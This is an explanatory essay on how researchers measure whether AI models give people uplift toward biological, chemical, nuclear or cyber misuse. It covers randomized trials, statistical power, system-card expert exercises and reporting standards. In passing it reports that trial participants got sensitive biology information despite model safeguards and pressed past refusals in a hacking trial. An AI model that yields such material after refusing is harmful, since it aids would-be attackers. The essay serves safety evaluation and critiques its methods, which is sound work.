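Small teams stood in for threat actors long before chatbots existed. In 1964, the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California set out to test whether a country with limited resources could design a nuclear weapon from published information alone. It gave the job to two physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, according to declassified records posted by the National Security Archive (2025). A third joined them in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. The project became known as the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried that some unknown "Nth" country would be next to get the bomb.

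The physicists completed a design after about three person-years of work. It went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, and they later learned that the weapon would have exploded with a force comparable to the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody built it, so this was an expert's judgment of a design. The judges had an unusual advantage because their laboratory had designed and tested real nuclear weapons.

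The organisers carefully controlled outside help. The team could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified material. A committee supervised the work, and the physicists could communicate with it only in writing, because they might have learned from a surprised expression that they were on the right track. This rule prevented accidental hints and left a record of any help they received. At Los Alamos, by contrast, experts stepped in when volunteers were stuck, and Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that their results are therefore not a "ground truth". Researchers running a demonstration with a chatbot could easily adopt the writing-only rule, and readers could then see which ideas came from the model and which from a colleague.

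James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report on the experiment, didn't think that just any three physicists would have succeeded. The laboratory hired selectively, and he put these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. This would be a serious flaw in a claim about the average physicist, but the three were a reasonable stand-in for a small state, because a government can choose its most capable people and needs only one team to succeed. They were a much worse stand-in for a terrorist group. Robert Selden, one of the three, later said that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if its members were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

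The team's tastes also affected the result. The physicists chose the more difficult of two known types of weapon, partly because they found it a more challenging and appealing problem. They acknowledged that they could have finished the simpler type much sooner. Two critics of the experiment, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, observed that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. A country might therefore have needed less than the team's three years for its first design. Smith and Lynch could have skewed their results similarly, since each chose an ambitious goal for reasons that an attacker might not share.

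The experiment had no comparison condition and didn't need one, because Livermore wanted to know whether published information was sufficient for a credible design, and one success by people without secret information could show that it was. If the laboratory had asked how much the published literature shortened the work, it would have needed another team without the literature. Questions about chatbots are usually of this second kind. The experiment covered only the design. The report assumed that the country would also need a reactor and processing plants to make the plutonium, at a cost of about $60 million, and hundreds of people to run them.

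### Testing one person with and without AI

A single operator can produce evidence of uplift, but only for that operator. In medicine, a trial can consist of one patient who switches between two treatments in random order. A demonstration can do the same with pairs of equally difficult tasks. One coin toss decides which task in each pair the operator does with AI, and a second decides which task comes first.

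The researcher in the ransomware case could do this with ten harmless programming tasks, arranged in five pairs, and record how long each one took to pass a functional check. If the AI made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to favour either condition. The chance that all five would favour the AI is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32 ≈ 0.03

This is a one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI if the AI had no effect. Such a result would be fairly good evidence that this researcher works faster with this model on tasks of this kind, but it would not be evidence about anyone else. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect. Eight pairs that all favoured the AI would meet it, with a p-value of 0.004.

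Small trials of this kind easily miss real effects. If the AI had an 80% chance of giving the better result in each pair, all five pairs in a five-pair trial would favour it only about a third of the time. If four did, the one-sided p-value would be 0.19, which is too weak to support much. Pass-or-fail results worsen this problem, because a pair in which the operator succeeds both times, or fails both times, gives no information about the difference. Recording the time taken, or how far the operator got, lets more pairs count.

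The software developer Mike Judge tried something similar on his own work in 2025. According to his description, quoted in Kling's *AI and Software Productivity*, he estimated how long each task would take by hand, then tossed a coin to decide whether to use AI, and recorded when he started and finished. Because he made the estimate first, the result of the toss could not influence it. After six weeks, he had no statistically significant result and thought he would need another four months of data. A post quoting from his article, *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025), adds that AI seemed to have slowed him down by a median of 21%, though he accepted that this might be chance. Judge had at least 25 years of experience, so the trial provided little evidence about beginners even before newer models made it out of date.

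The random order matters because people improve with practice. If an operator did all the unaided tasks first, the AI would get credit for what the operator learned from them. The answers Riedl and Weidmann analysed had this weakness, since everyone worked alone before working with AI. To check its effect, they added 3,056 further answers and estimated the effects of practice and fatigue separately. Neither explained the gains, and the main results had, if anything, slightly understated the benefit of AI.

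Random order can't remove every effect of learning. A drug usually wears off before a patient starts the next treatment, but an operator who learns a method from the AI will still know it during the next unaided task. This makes the unaided results look better and the uplift look smaller. Using a different task each time helps only if what the operator learns from one doesn't apply to the others. The operator also always knows when they are using the AI, whereas a patient can take a placebo without realising it. Someone making a film about dangerous AI might try harder with the chatbot than without it. An independent judge who doesn't know which products involved AI can prevent bias in the scoring, but not in the operator's effort.

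Such a trial also takes more time than many demonstrations allow. Smith, for example, could hardly have built ten drones. Trials like this are most practical for short tasks or for single steps of a long one. When they test only single steps, the researchers still have to show that the steps fit together.

The method suits experts much better than novices, because an expert's skill changes little over ten tasks. A novice who has finished five pairs has done the job ten times, five of them with an AI tutor, and no longer represents the novices the trial was meant to study. To measure how AI affects first attempts, researchers need a different novice for each one, and enough novices to compare those who had the AI with those who did not.

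## How do controlled trials measure uplift, and what have they found?

A controlled trial measures uplift by setting two groups of people the same task, letting only one group use the AI, and comparing how many in each group succeed. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the largest laboratory trial so far. The research non-profit Active Site ran it for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They worked on five tasks, three of which formed the "core sequence" for producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless stand-in virus.

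### How a trial works

An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to get the AI and 76 to go without it. If participants had chosen for themselves, the more determined ones might have asked for the AI, and the effect of their determination would have looked like an effect of the AI. Random assignment tends to even out such differences, including ones that nobody thought to measure. The statistician used random numbers that NIST publishes, so outsiders could check that nobody had steered promising participants into either group.

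The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. Filters blocked chatbots and AI search summaries. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety filters that screen for dangerous biology. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group, so the training can't explain a difference between the groups. Four people in the internet group later admitted to using AI occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any of the conclusions.

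To keep the scorers from learning who had used AI, the team gave each participant a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers who took no part in the scoring collected the samples and mixed the groups together. This precaution helped when, after the trial ended, the team cut the pass mark for making the virus to a fifth of its original level. Anyone who knew the results could have picked a mark that favoured one group, but the team made the change before the analysts learned who had used AI.

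Registration in advance protects against a different kind of selection. Researchers with five tasks and several ways of scoring each can usually find some comparison that looks impressive. Even if the AI made no difference to any of five independent outcomes, there would be a 23% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. Hong and colleagues therefore put their main outcome, completing the whole core sequence, on a dated public record before the participants started. They registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before they knew who was in which group.

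### Two ways to state an effect

In the cell-growing task, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of the 76 without it (55.3%). The difference is 13.5 percentage points, and the ratio of the two rates is 1.25. The difference is more useful for estimating how many more people could do something, while the ratio is easier to compare across tasks of unequal difficulty. Readers can calculate both if a report gives the two success rates.

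Some studies instead report an odds ratio, where the odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. For the same cell-growing results, the odds ratio is 1.8. The measure is valid and mathematically convenient, but readers who mistake it for a ratio of success rates will think the effect is much larger than it is.

### How many people a trial needs

Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, the number of people needed in each group is about

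n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The factor 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. The table also shows group sizes, rounded to the nearest ten, for the stricter 0.5% false-alarm risk that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends.

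| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group (5% risk) | People per group (0.5% risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 730 |
| 5% | 20% | 70 | 120 |
| 12% | 27% | 110 | 180 |
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 70 | 110 |

Few trials are large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people in each group and a 5% success rate in the control group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect only if AI raises the rate to about 23%.

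Hong and colleagues planned their trial around the last row of the table, expecting 18.8% of people to complete the core sequence without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculated that about 75 people per group would give them 90% power with a test that detects only improvement. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. All four predicted rates were far too high.

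### What the Active Site trial found

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Making the stand-in virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better.

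The group with AI did slightly worse on the outcome the researchers had chosen in advance, so the trial does not prove uplift, but it does not rule it out either. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result, a success rate about 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

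A few unusually able people may also have decided the outcome. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at making the virus, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, so the same people tended to succeed at both tasks. Random assignment balances ability on average, but the nine or so most capable participants could still have been split unevenly between the groups.

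Four of the 77 novices using mid-2025 chatbots completed the sequence in eight weeks, which suggests a true completion rate of between about 2% and 13% for novices with these models in these conditions. The forecast of 27% is well above that range, so the trial rules it out regardless of the ratio between the groups.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that AI would raise success on a "typical" task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. For the core sequence, it estimates a factor of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). These are probably better estimates of the effect's size than 0.79, because they draw on many more successes. But the researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and both intervals include 1, which would mean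 no effect.

The clearest signs that AI helped came from progress partway through the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. (Active Site's summary says 16 of 17.) Using their model, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% for each task that AI helped people get further. The 21 steps are weaker evidence than they sound, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so one group's early lead can persist through a whole task. Still, people with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a faster start could matter to a novice with more than eight weeks.

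Among the 128 participants who attended regularly, 80% of those with AI succeeded in growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison is less trustworthy than the one that includes everyone, because the AI may have influenced who kept attending after random assignment. Hong and colleagues were right to base their main result on all 153 participants and to count the 25 who did not attend regularly as failures.

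Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used the models most didn't do better at growing cells than those who used them least. The reanalysis of the notebooks found that bad advice from the models accounted for many of the failures at assembling DNA.

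The nine people who finished did three separate tasks in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, and did not have to use the product of one task in the next, so even they had not made a virus from start to finish. Hong and colleagues caution against concluding that such a person could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project alone.

### A task that was too easy

The Los Alamos pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues had the opposite difficulty, because people could do much of the work without AI. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The researchers randomly assigned five of them to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use only the internet.

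| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Made the protein, as confirmed by laboratory analysis | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

If AI made no difference, a gap at least as favourable to AI as the threefold one in the first row would occur by chance about 26% of the time. For each of the other two rows, the chance is 50%. The bottom row is the best check of whether the procedure worked, because one person in each group finished it without any detectable protein. Help from the experts makes the internet group's later successes hard to interpret.

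Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that a good task is one that almost nobody can do without AI, which leaves room to measure improvement. The Active Site trial met that condition but still had trouble, because almost nobody could do its core sequence with AI either. Researchers also need a task that becomes achievable with AI, and they can't know whether a task qualifies until they have tested it. The Los Alamos team would also let people attempt every stage even if they failed the one before, which would show where AI helps but not whether anyone could complete the whole task.

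### The same models on written and computer-based tasks

The first trials used written tasks. In 2024, a RAND study asked teams to plan hypothetical biological attacks and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot. An OpenAI study that year gave biologists and students written questions about creating a biological threat and found small gains with GPT-4 that were not statistically significant.

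Much larger gains appeared with models from 2025. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team, mainly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

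The main models were mostly the ones the Active Site participants had used, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The contrast between the two studies is therefore good evidence that a large gain in answering questions doesn't always produce a similar gain in a laboratory. The reason is unclear, because the studies also differed in their participants, time limits and topics.

The figure of 4.16 may be an odds ratio. Zhang and colleagues describe a roughly fourfold improvement on one set of problems as the most extreme case, which is hard to reconcile with a 4.16-fold improvement in accuracy overall. A rise in accuracy from 20% to 51%, for example, multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 but the accuracy by only about 2.5. The gain would still be large, and the lower end of the interval is well above 1.

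The design was also weaker than the Active Site trial's. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects like English and philosophy did most of the written problems, alternating between working with AI and without it. This removes differences in ability between the two conditions, but many answers came from very few people. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the programming problems in separate groups, typically one problem each. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A few novices found some of the questions posted online, so the team stopped using one set early.

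The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. Users can lower the combined score by overruling a correct answer or asking a poor question. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that novices were not using the models as effectively as they could, so the measured uplift may be lower than practised users would achieve. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

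### A trial of cyber attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run a similar trial for hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted practice attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The tasks included three complete attack chains, in which completing each step made the next one possible.

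On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody in either group finished the two harder chains. Most of the estimated gains in completing a chain were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues say there is limited evidence that novices benefit more.

That caution is justified. If the 157 people had been evenly divided between novices and technical participants, and half of each had used AI, each of the four groups would have had about 39 people. The margin of error on an 18-point gain could then be as wide as 22 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that showing one kind of person gains more than another takes about four times as many participants as a simple comparison.

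AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift because the AI seemed to supply basic skills and enough motivation to continue. Similarly, in the laboratory, people with AI started more tasks and got further into them. Among those who completed a challenge, novices with AI were 2.2 times as fast as novices without it, and technical participants with AI were 1.4 times as fast as those without it, but neither difference is statistically significant. Both figures also exclude everyone who failed, so they would understate the time AI saved if it enabled some slower people to finish.

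Half of the RAND participants with AI access were refused at least once, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. The trial therefore measured how much models help with their safeguards on, whereas Active Site used models without biological safety filters. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards, or used a model without them, might gain more than the RAND participants did.

The trial was already out of date when RAND published it at the end of May. In April, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Anthropic's models work through long tasks by themselves. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours, and nearly all of them failed the harder challenges.

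Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible because their prompts contained no real knowledge of hacking, but the operators were researchers who knew the challenges and occasionally had to deal with stalled programs. Nobody gave the tool to a new group of novices. At least one model also used progress that a different model had made on a target, which reduced its time and cost. The earlier trial is still valuable because it shows how people without such a tool performed on the same challenges.

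### Trials with experts

AI companies also want to know whether a model helps people who are already skilled, because experts are the most likely to be able to create new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September, treats it as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones. One reason is that the model still has several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in an earlier model and that limit how far it can replace scarce experts.

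The latest results come from the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The card describes two exercises, one about bacteriophages and the other about rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours and submitted reports, which graders scored. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the first exercise and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

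No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but had "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". For example, the model cited research that was only superficially relevant, presented minor variations on existing work as new, and was poor at telling which technical details mattered. The plans therefore lacked judgment about what would work, which the experts were supposed to provide. It is unclear whether the experts failed to notice the model's mistakes or had too little time to correct them.

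The graders estimated the figure of 15 days, and the participants' statements are estimates too. Such estimates can be wrong, as when software developers misjudged their own speed, so they don't replace a group of experts who attempt the same exercise without AI. A long report of marginal material could also take many days to reproduce and still be useless. The feasibility scores are more informative about danger, although they too are based on reading rather than tests.

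*Section 2*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a trial in which participants wrote virology protocols. Those using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People using the older Opus model made fewer errors than people using the newer one, which suggests that differences between participants, or chance, affected the averages. In a separate exercise about catastrophic scenarios, graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the AI and likely to succeed.

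The Sequitur Research test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra was not a trial of this kind, because the model worked alone.

Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 hasn't crossed the threshold for novel weapons but complains that nobody outside the company knows which score would have crossed it. His criticism is fair, because a company that published its threshold before the exercise could no longer adjust it after seeing the result, just as researchers can't once they have registered their main outcome.

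### Why the results are hard to apply

The most distinctive problem raised in Paskov and colleagues' interviews is that the AI can change during a study. A drug stays the same throughout a medical trial, but a company may update a chatbot overnight without announcing it. One researcher noticed more refusals from what was supposedly the same model and could no longer access the earlier version. If some participants use the old version and others use the new one, their average result doesn't show the effect of either version.

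Active Site openly added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to its trial when they came out, the second only a few days before the trial ended. Everyone in the AI group got the new models at the same time, so the comparison with the internet group remained fair. But the result reflects access to the best models of that summer and can't be attributed to any one of them.

The comparison group's tools change as well. Search engines now answer questions with AI, so researchers have to block ordinary search features to create an internet-only group. Such a group may soon represent how people used to work rather than how an attacker without the newest model would work. Researchers could instead compare each new model with the one before it, but that can hide a large cumulative change. If three successive models raise novices' success rate from 5% to 10%, then 15%, then 20%, each adds only five percentage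 points, but together they quadruple the rate. One of the researchers called this the "boiling frog" problem.

Users also get better at using AI. A beginner may gain little from a model today and much more from the same model after six months of practice. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. A trial measures what people can do with a model now, while a company deciding whether to release it needs to know what they'll be able to do with it in a year or two. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that studies often confuse these two questions.

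Participants also differ from attackers. Students paid by the hour may give up sooner than someone with a cause, and they can't legally or ethically attempt the real task. But they are given a laboratory and a safety officer, while an attacker has to find equipment and avoid the police. There is no good reason to assume that these errors cancel out, and METR, which took part in the Active Site trial, says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

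Participants may also talk to each other or cheat, and those in the comparison group can find a chatbot far more easily than patients in a medical trial can find an experimental drug. Paying participants for success makes them more like motivated attackers but gives the comparison group a reason to cheat. People who work at home for months behave more naturally than people in a supervised room, but they are much harder to keep from using AI.

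Finally, a trial covers only one route to harm. AI that doesn't help people with that route may still help with another that the researchers didn't test. Readers often can't judge how serious these problems are, because companies and governments withhold details for commercial or security reasons. One researcher said that readers may not even learn from a system card whether participants had a day or a week. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, including three that the people running them did not expect to publish at all.

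### Proposed remedies

Some of the problems have straightforward solutions. Companies could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study. Besides training everyone to use AI, researchers could test participants' skill beforehand and divide the skilled users evenly between the groups. To discourage cheating, they could provide restricted laptops, as Active Site did, and promise at the end that nobody who admits to cheating will lose money. An advisory board could decide which details of sensitive results to publish and which to show only to officials.

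Other suggestions are less suited to studying misuse. One of the researchers recommended studying products that companies release to some customers before others, since the delay creates a comparison group. This could work for measuring office productivity, but attacks are too rare and too well hidden for the effect of a few weeks' earlier access to be detectable. Another proposed testing a study on AI agents before recruiting people. That might expose a badly designed task cheaply, but it won't show where people lack the manual skill or patience to complete the task.

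*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* collects 33 recommendations. It recommends, for example, that researchers analyze all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, track who actually used the AI, and give both groups the same screen layout so that the effect of a better interface isn't mistaken for that of a better model. It also recommends stating before the trial how large an effect would matter in practice, because a trial can detect an effect too small to worry about or miss a small one that is important, as with a rare catastrophe.

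The guidelines also include a template for stating a result, with spaces for the people, the task, the AI, the comparison, the size of the effect and the period. For the Active Site trial, it would read roughly: among novices attempting three core laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 AI models changed the completion rate by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95% interval about −10 to +7), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. A headline such as "AI doesn't help novices make viruses" omits most of these details. Applying the result to newer models, other people or a complete attack requires further evidence.

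Independent repetition may be the most important recommendation and the hardest to follow. The guidelines note that when researchers repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half as large as in the originals. Nobody has yet repeated any of the large uplift trials with new participants and the same models, and the models may be obsolete before anyone can. The guidelines also acknowledge that no one has tested whether following them leads to better studies.

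METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on each new model in between. It does not see money as the main obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. But the trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Adding another model to a trial is relatively cheap because all the models can share one comparison group, although each still needs enough of its own users.

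The proposal depends on decisions being reversible. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that a company runs on its own computers, the company can tighten the safeguards within days. It can't do that with a model that people have downloaded, so for those models, trial results that arrive six months after release are too late.

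## How should uncertainty and untested claims be reported?

Researchers can run a sound test and still mislead people by leaving out which model they used, how often it failed or which steps they never attempted. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, is meant to prevent such omissions. Its creators, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

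### The STREAM checklist

The standard has 28 items in six groups. No single test needs them all, because some apply only to human graders and others only to AI graders.

| Group | What the report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3 items) | The capability and threat actor that the test concerns; the scores that would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer |
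| Construction and scoring (9) | The number and format of the questions; who wrote and checked the answer key; the graders' qualifications, procedure and level of agreement, or the AI grader's identity, instructions and agreement with other graders |
| Elicitation (3) | The exact version of the model; the safeguards that were on; the prompts, tools and effort used |
| Performance (3) | Representative results, such as the average and the best; the statistical uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
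| Baseline (5) | Who the human comparison group were, how they were recruited, how they worked and what they scored, or why a human baseline would not suit the test and what replaces it |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and how the results support it; the results that would have changed it; a forecast for the near future; the time allowed for interpretation before release; any notable disagreements |

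Companies often test a near-final version of a model and release a slightly different one, so readers need to know whether the tested version is the one that was released. They also need to know which AI grader was used, if any, because AI graders can favour answers from models in their own family. The report should also include whether the company decided before or after the test which scores would count as reassuring or alarming.

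An item earns half a point for a minimum answer and a full point for a complete one. The points measure the quality of the reporting rather than the test, so a company could earn full marks for a thorough account of a badly designed benchmark. A high score means that outsiders have the information they need to find the test's flaws, but the model may still be unsafe.

The first version covers benchmarks only. A write-up of a demonstration with a human operator also needs to report the operator's skills, any help they received, every run, and the comparison condition if there was one. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sensibly suggests starting by explaining what use the evaluation is meant to inform.

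### What companies left out

In October 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with version 1 of the standard, then the latest. All three reports predate the standard, so the audit shows what the companies disclosed without being asked, not whether they comply. The auditors had also helped to write the standard, though they invited the companies to dispute their judgments.

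At least one report met 16 of the 23 items in part or in full, and no report met the other seven. But the best-documented test in the o3 report met only 11 of 20 applicable items at least in part, compared with 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. Each company could therefore improve its reporting a good deal by copying what the others already do.

No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion. A sample question matters most when a test is private. Anthropic tested Opus 4 on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether answering them required the model to recall facts or to plan.

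The Gemini report had error bars but no human scores. It showed that the new model was better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect because the experts had answered a harder version of one test.

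### Which AI the result is about

A complete report can still give readers the wrong idea of what AI can do if the model tested was already out of date. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers, almost all published between January 2022 and April 2026, that tested language models in fields like medicine, law, coding and education. For each paper, it compared the strongest model tested with the strongest one publicly available at the time, measuring the gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

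| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Median gap behind the best available model | 10.45 points |
| Growth of the gap | 4.07 points a year |
| Abstracts that draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general | 52.5% |
| Full papers that give the date of the tests | 18.4% |
| Papers on reasoning models that disclose whether reasoning was on | 2.2% of abstracts, 21.2% of full papers |
| Full papers that disclose every applicable setting | 1.2% |

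The best models improved by about 12.5 points a year over most of this period, so the median paper was roughly ten months behind. That figure depends heavily on Gringras and Salahshoor's guess that tests took place about six months before publication, which they needed because most papers gave no test date. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a one-year delay lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a known date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months. There is strong evidence that papers lag behind, but the size of the lag is uncertain.

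Nobody repeated the papers' tests on newer models, so the audit can't show how many conclusions would change. Gringras and Salahshoor had predicted that the papers with discouraging results would be the ones that tested especially weak models, but they did not find this pattern in the audit.

A result from an outdated model could be falsely reassuring in misuse research, which these papers do not cover. Hong and colleagues guarded against false reassurance by putting "Mid-2025" in the title of their laboratory trial.

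The audit comes with a 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI. It covers:

- the exact model version, how the researchers accessed it and when
- why they chose that model from its family, what kind of AI the conclusion is about, and what they compared it with
- whether reasoning was on and with how much effort, along with the tools, supporting software and prompts
- the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence

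Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals reject a paper without review if it lacks the model version, the kind of AI its conclusion is about or, where relevant, the reasoning setting. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. Their separate specification instead treats the version and the test date as essential, and they have not yet reconciled the two rules. For misuse research, the test date is surely essential, because companies can change a model without changing its name.

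### Statistical uncertainty and doubt about the test

Some conventions for reporting numbers follow from the earlier arithmetic. A write-up should include the total number of attempts, counting abandoned ones, and explain when and why the attempts stopped. It should give the average result as well as the best. It should also give an interval and state which sources of variation the interval covers. For example, an interval might cover chance variation between runs but not differences between operators.

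A confidence interval doesn't cover the possibility that the test measures the wrong thing. For example, in the o3 report, OpenAI gave o3 and its predecessor o1 a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which they had to pick one correct answer. Both scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio, which created the test, later tested both models on its recommended version, in which they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

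More runs of the easier version would have narrowed the interval around 59% without revealing the difference, possibly because both models had reached the highest score this version could usefully measure. OpenAI disclosed the format, but a reader would have needed to know why it mattered. A report should therefore state doubts about the test in a separate sentence rather than rely on an error bar to convey all the uncertainty.

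The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) lists several such doubts. Evaluators may be unable to reproduce an attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and imitating an attack realistically may be too dangerous or unethical. An inexpensive benchmark may suggest a danger that more realistic testing doesn't confirm. Harm usually requires a chain of tasks, and a model may help with only a few of them.

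The guidance is voluntary, and the last of its seven objectives is to disclose how a developer manages misuse risk. The current version is a second public draft from January 2025. NIST added an appendix on evaluation methods after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists nothing after the second consultation closed in March 2025. The guidance is therefore useful as a list of problems, but it has no binding rules for companies to break.

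### Fixed words for probability

When evaluators can't calculate an interval, they often use words like "unlikely" and "possible", which readers interpret very differently. Intelligence agencies address the same problem by giving each word a fixed range of probabilities. American analysts follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, and British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick.

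| US term | Range | UK term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
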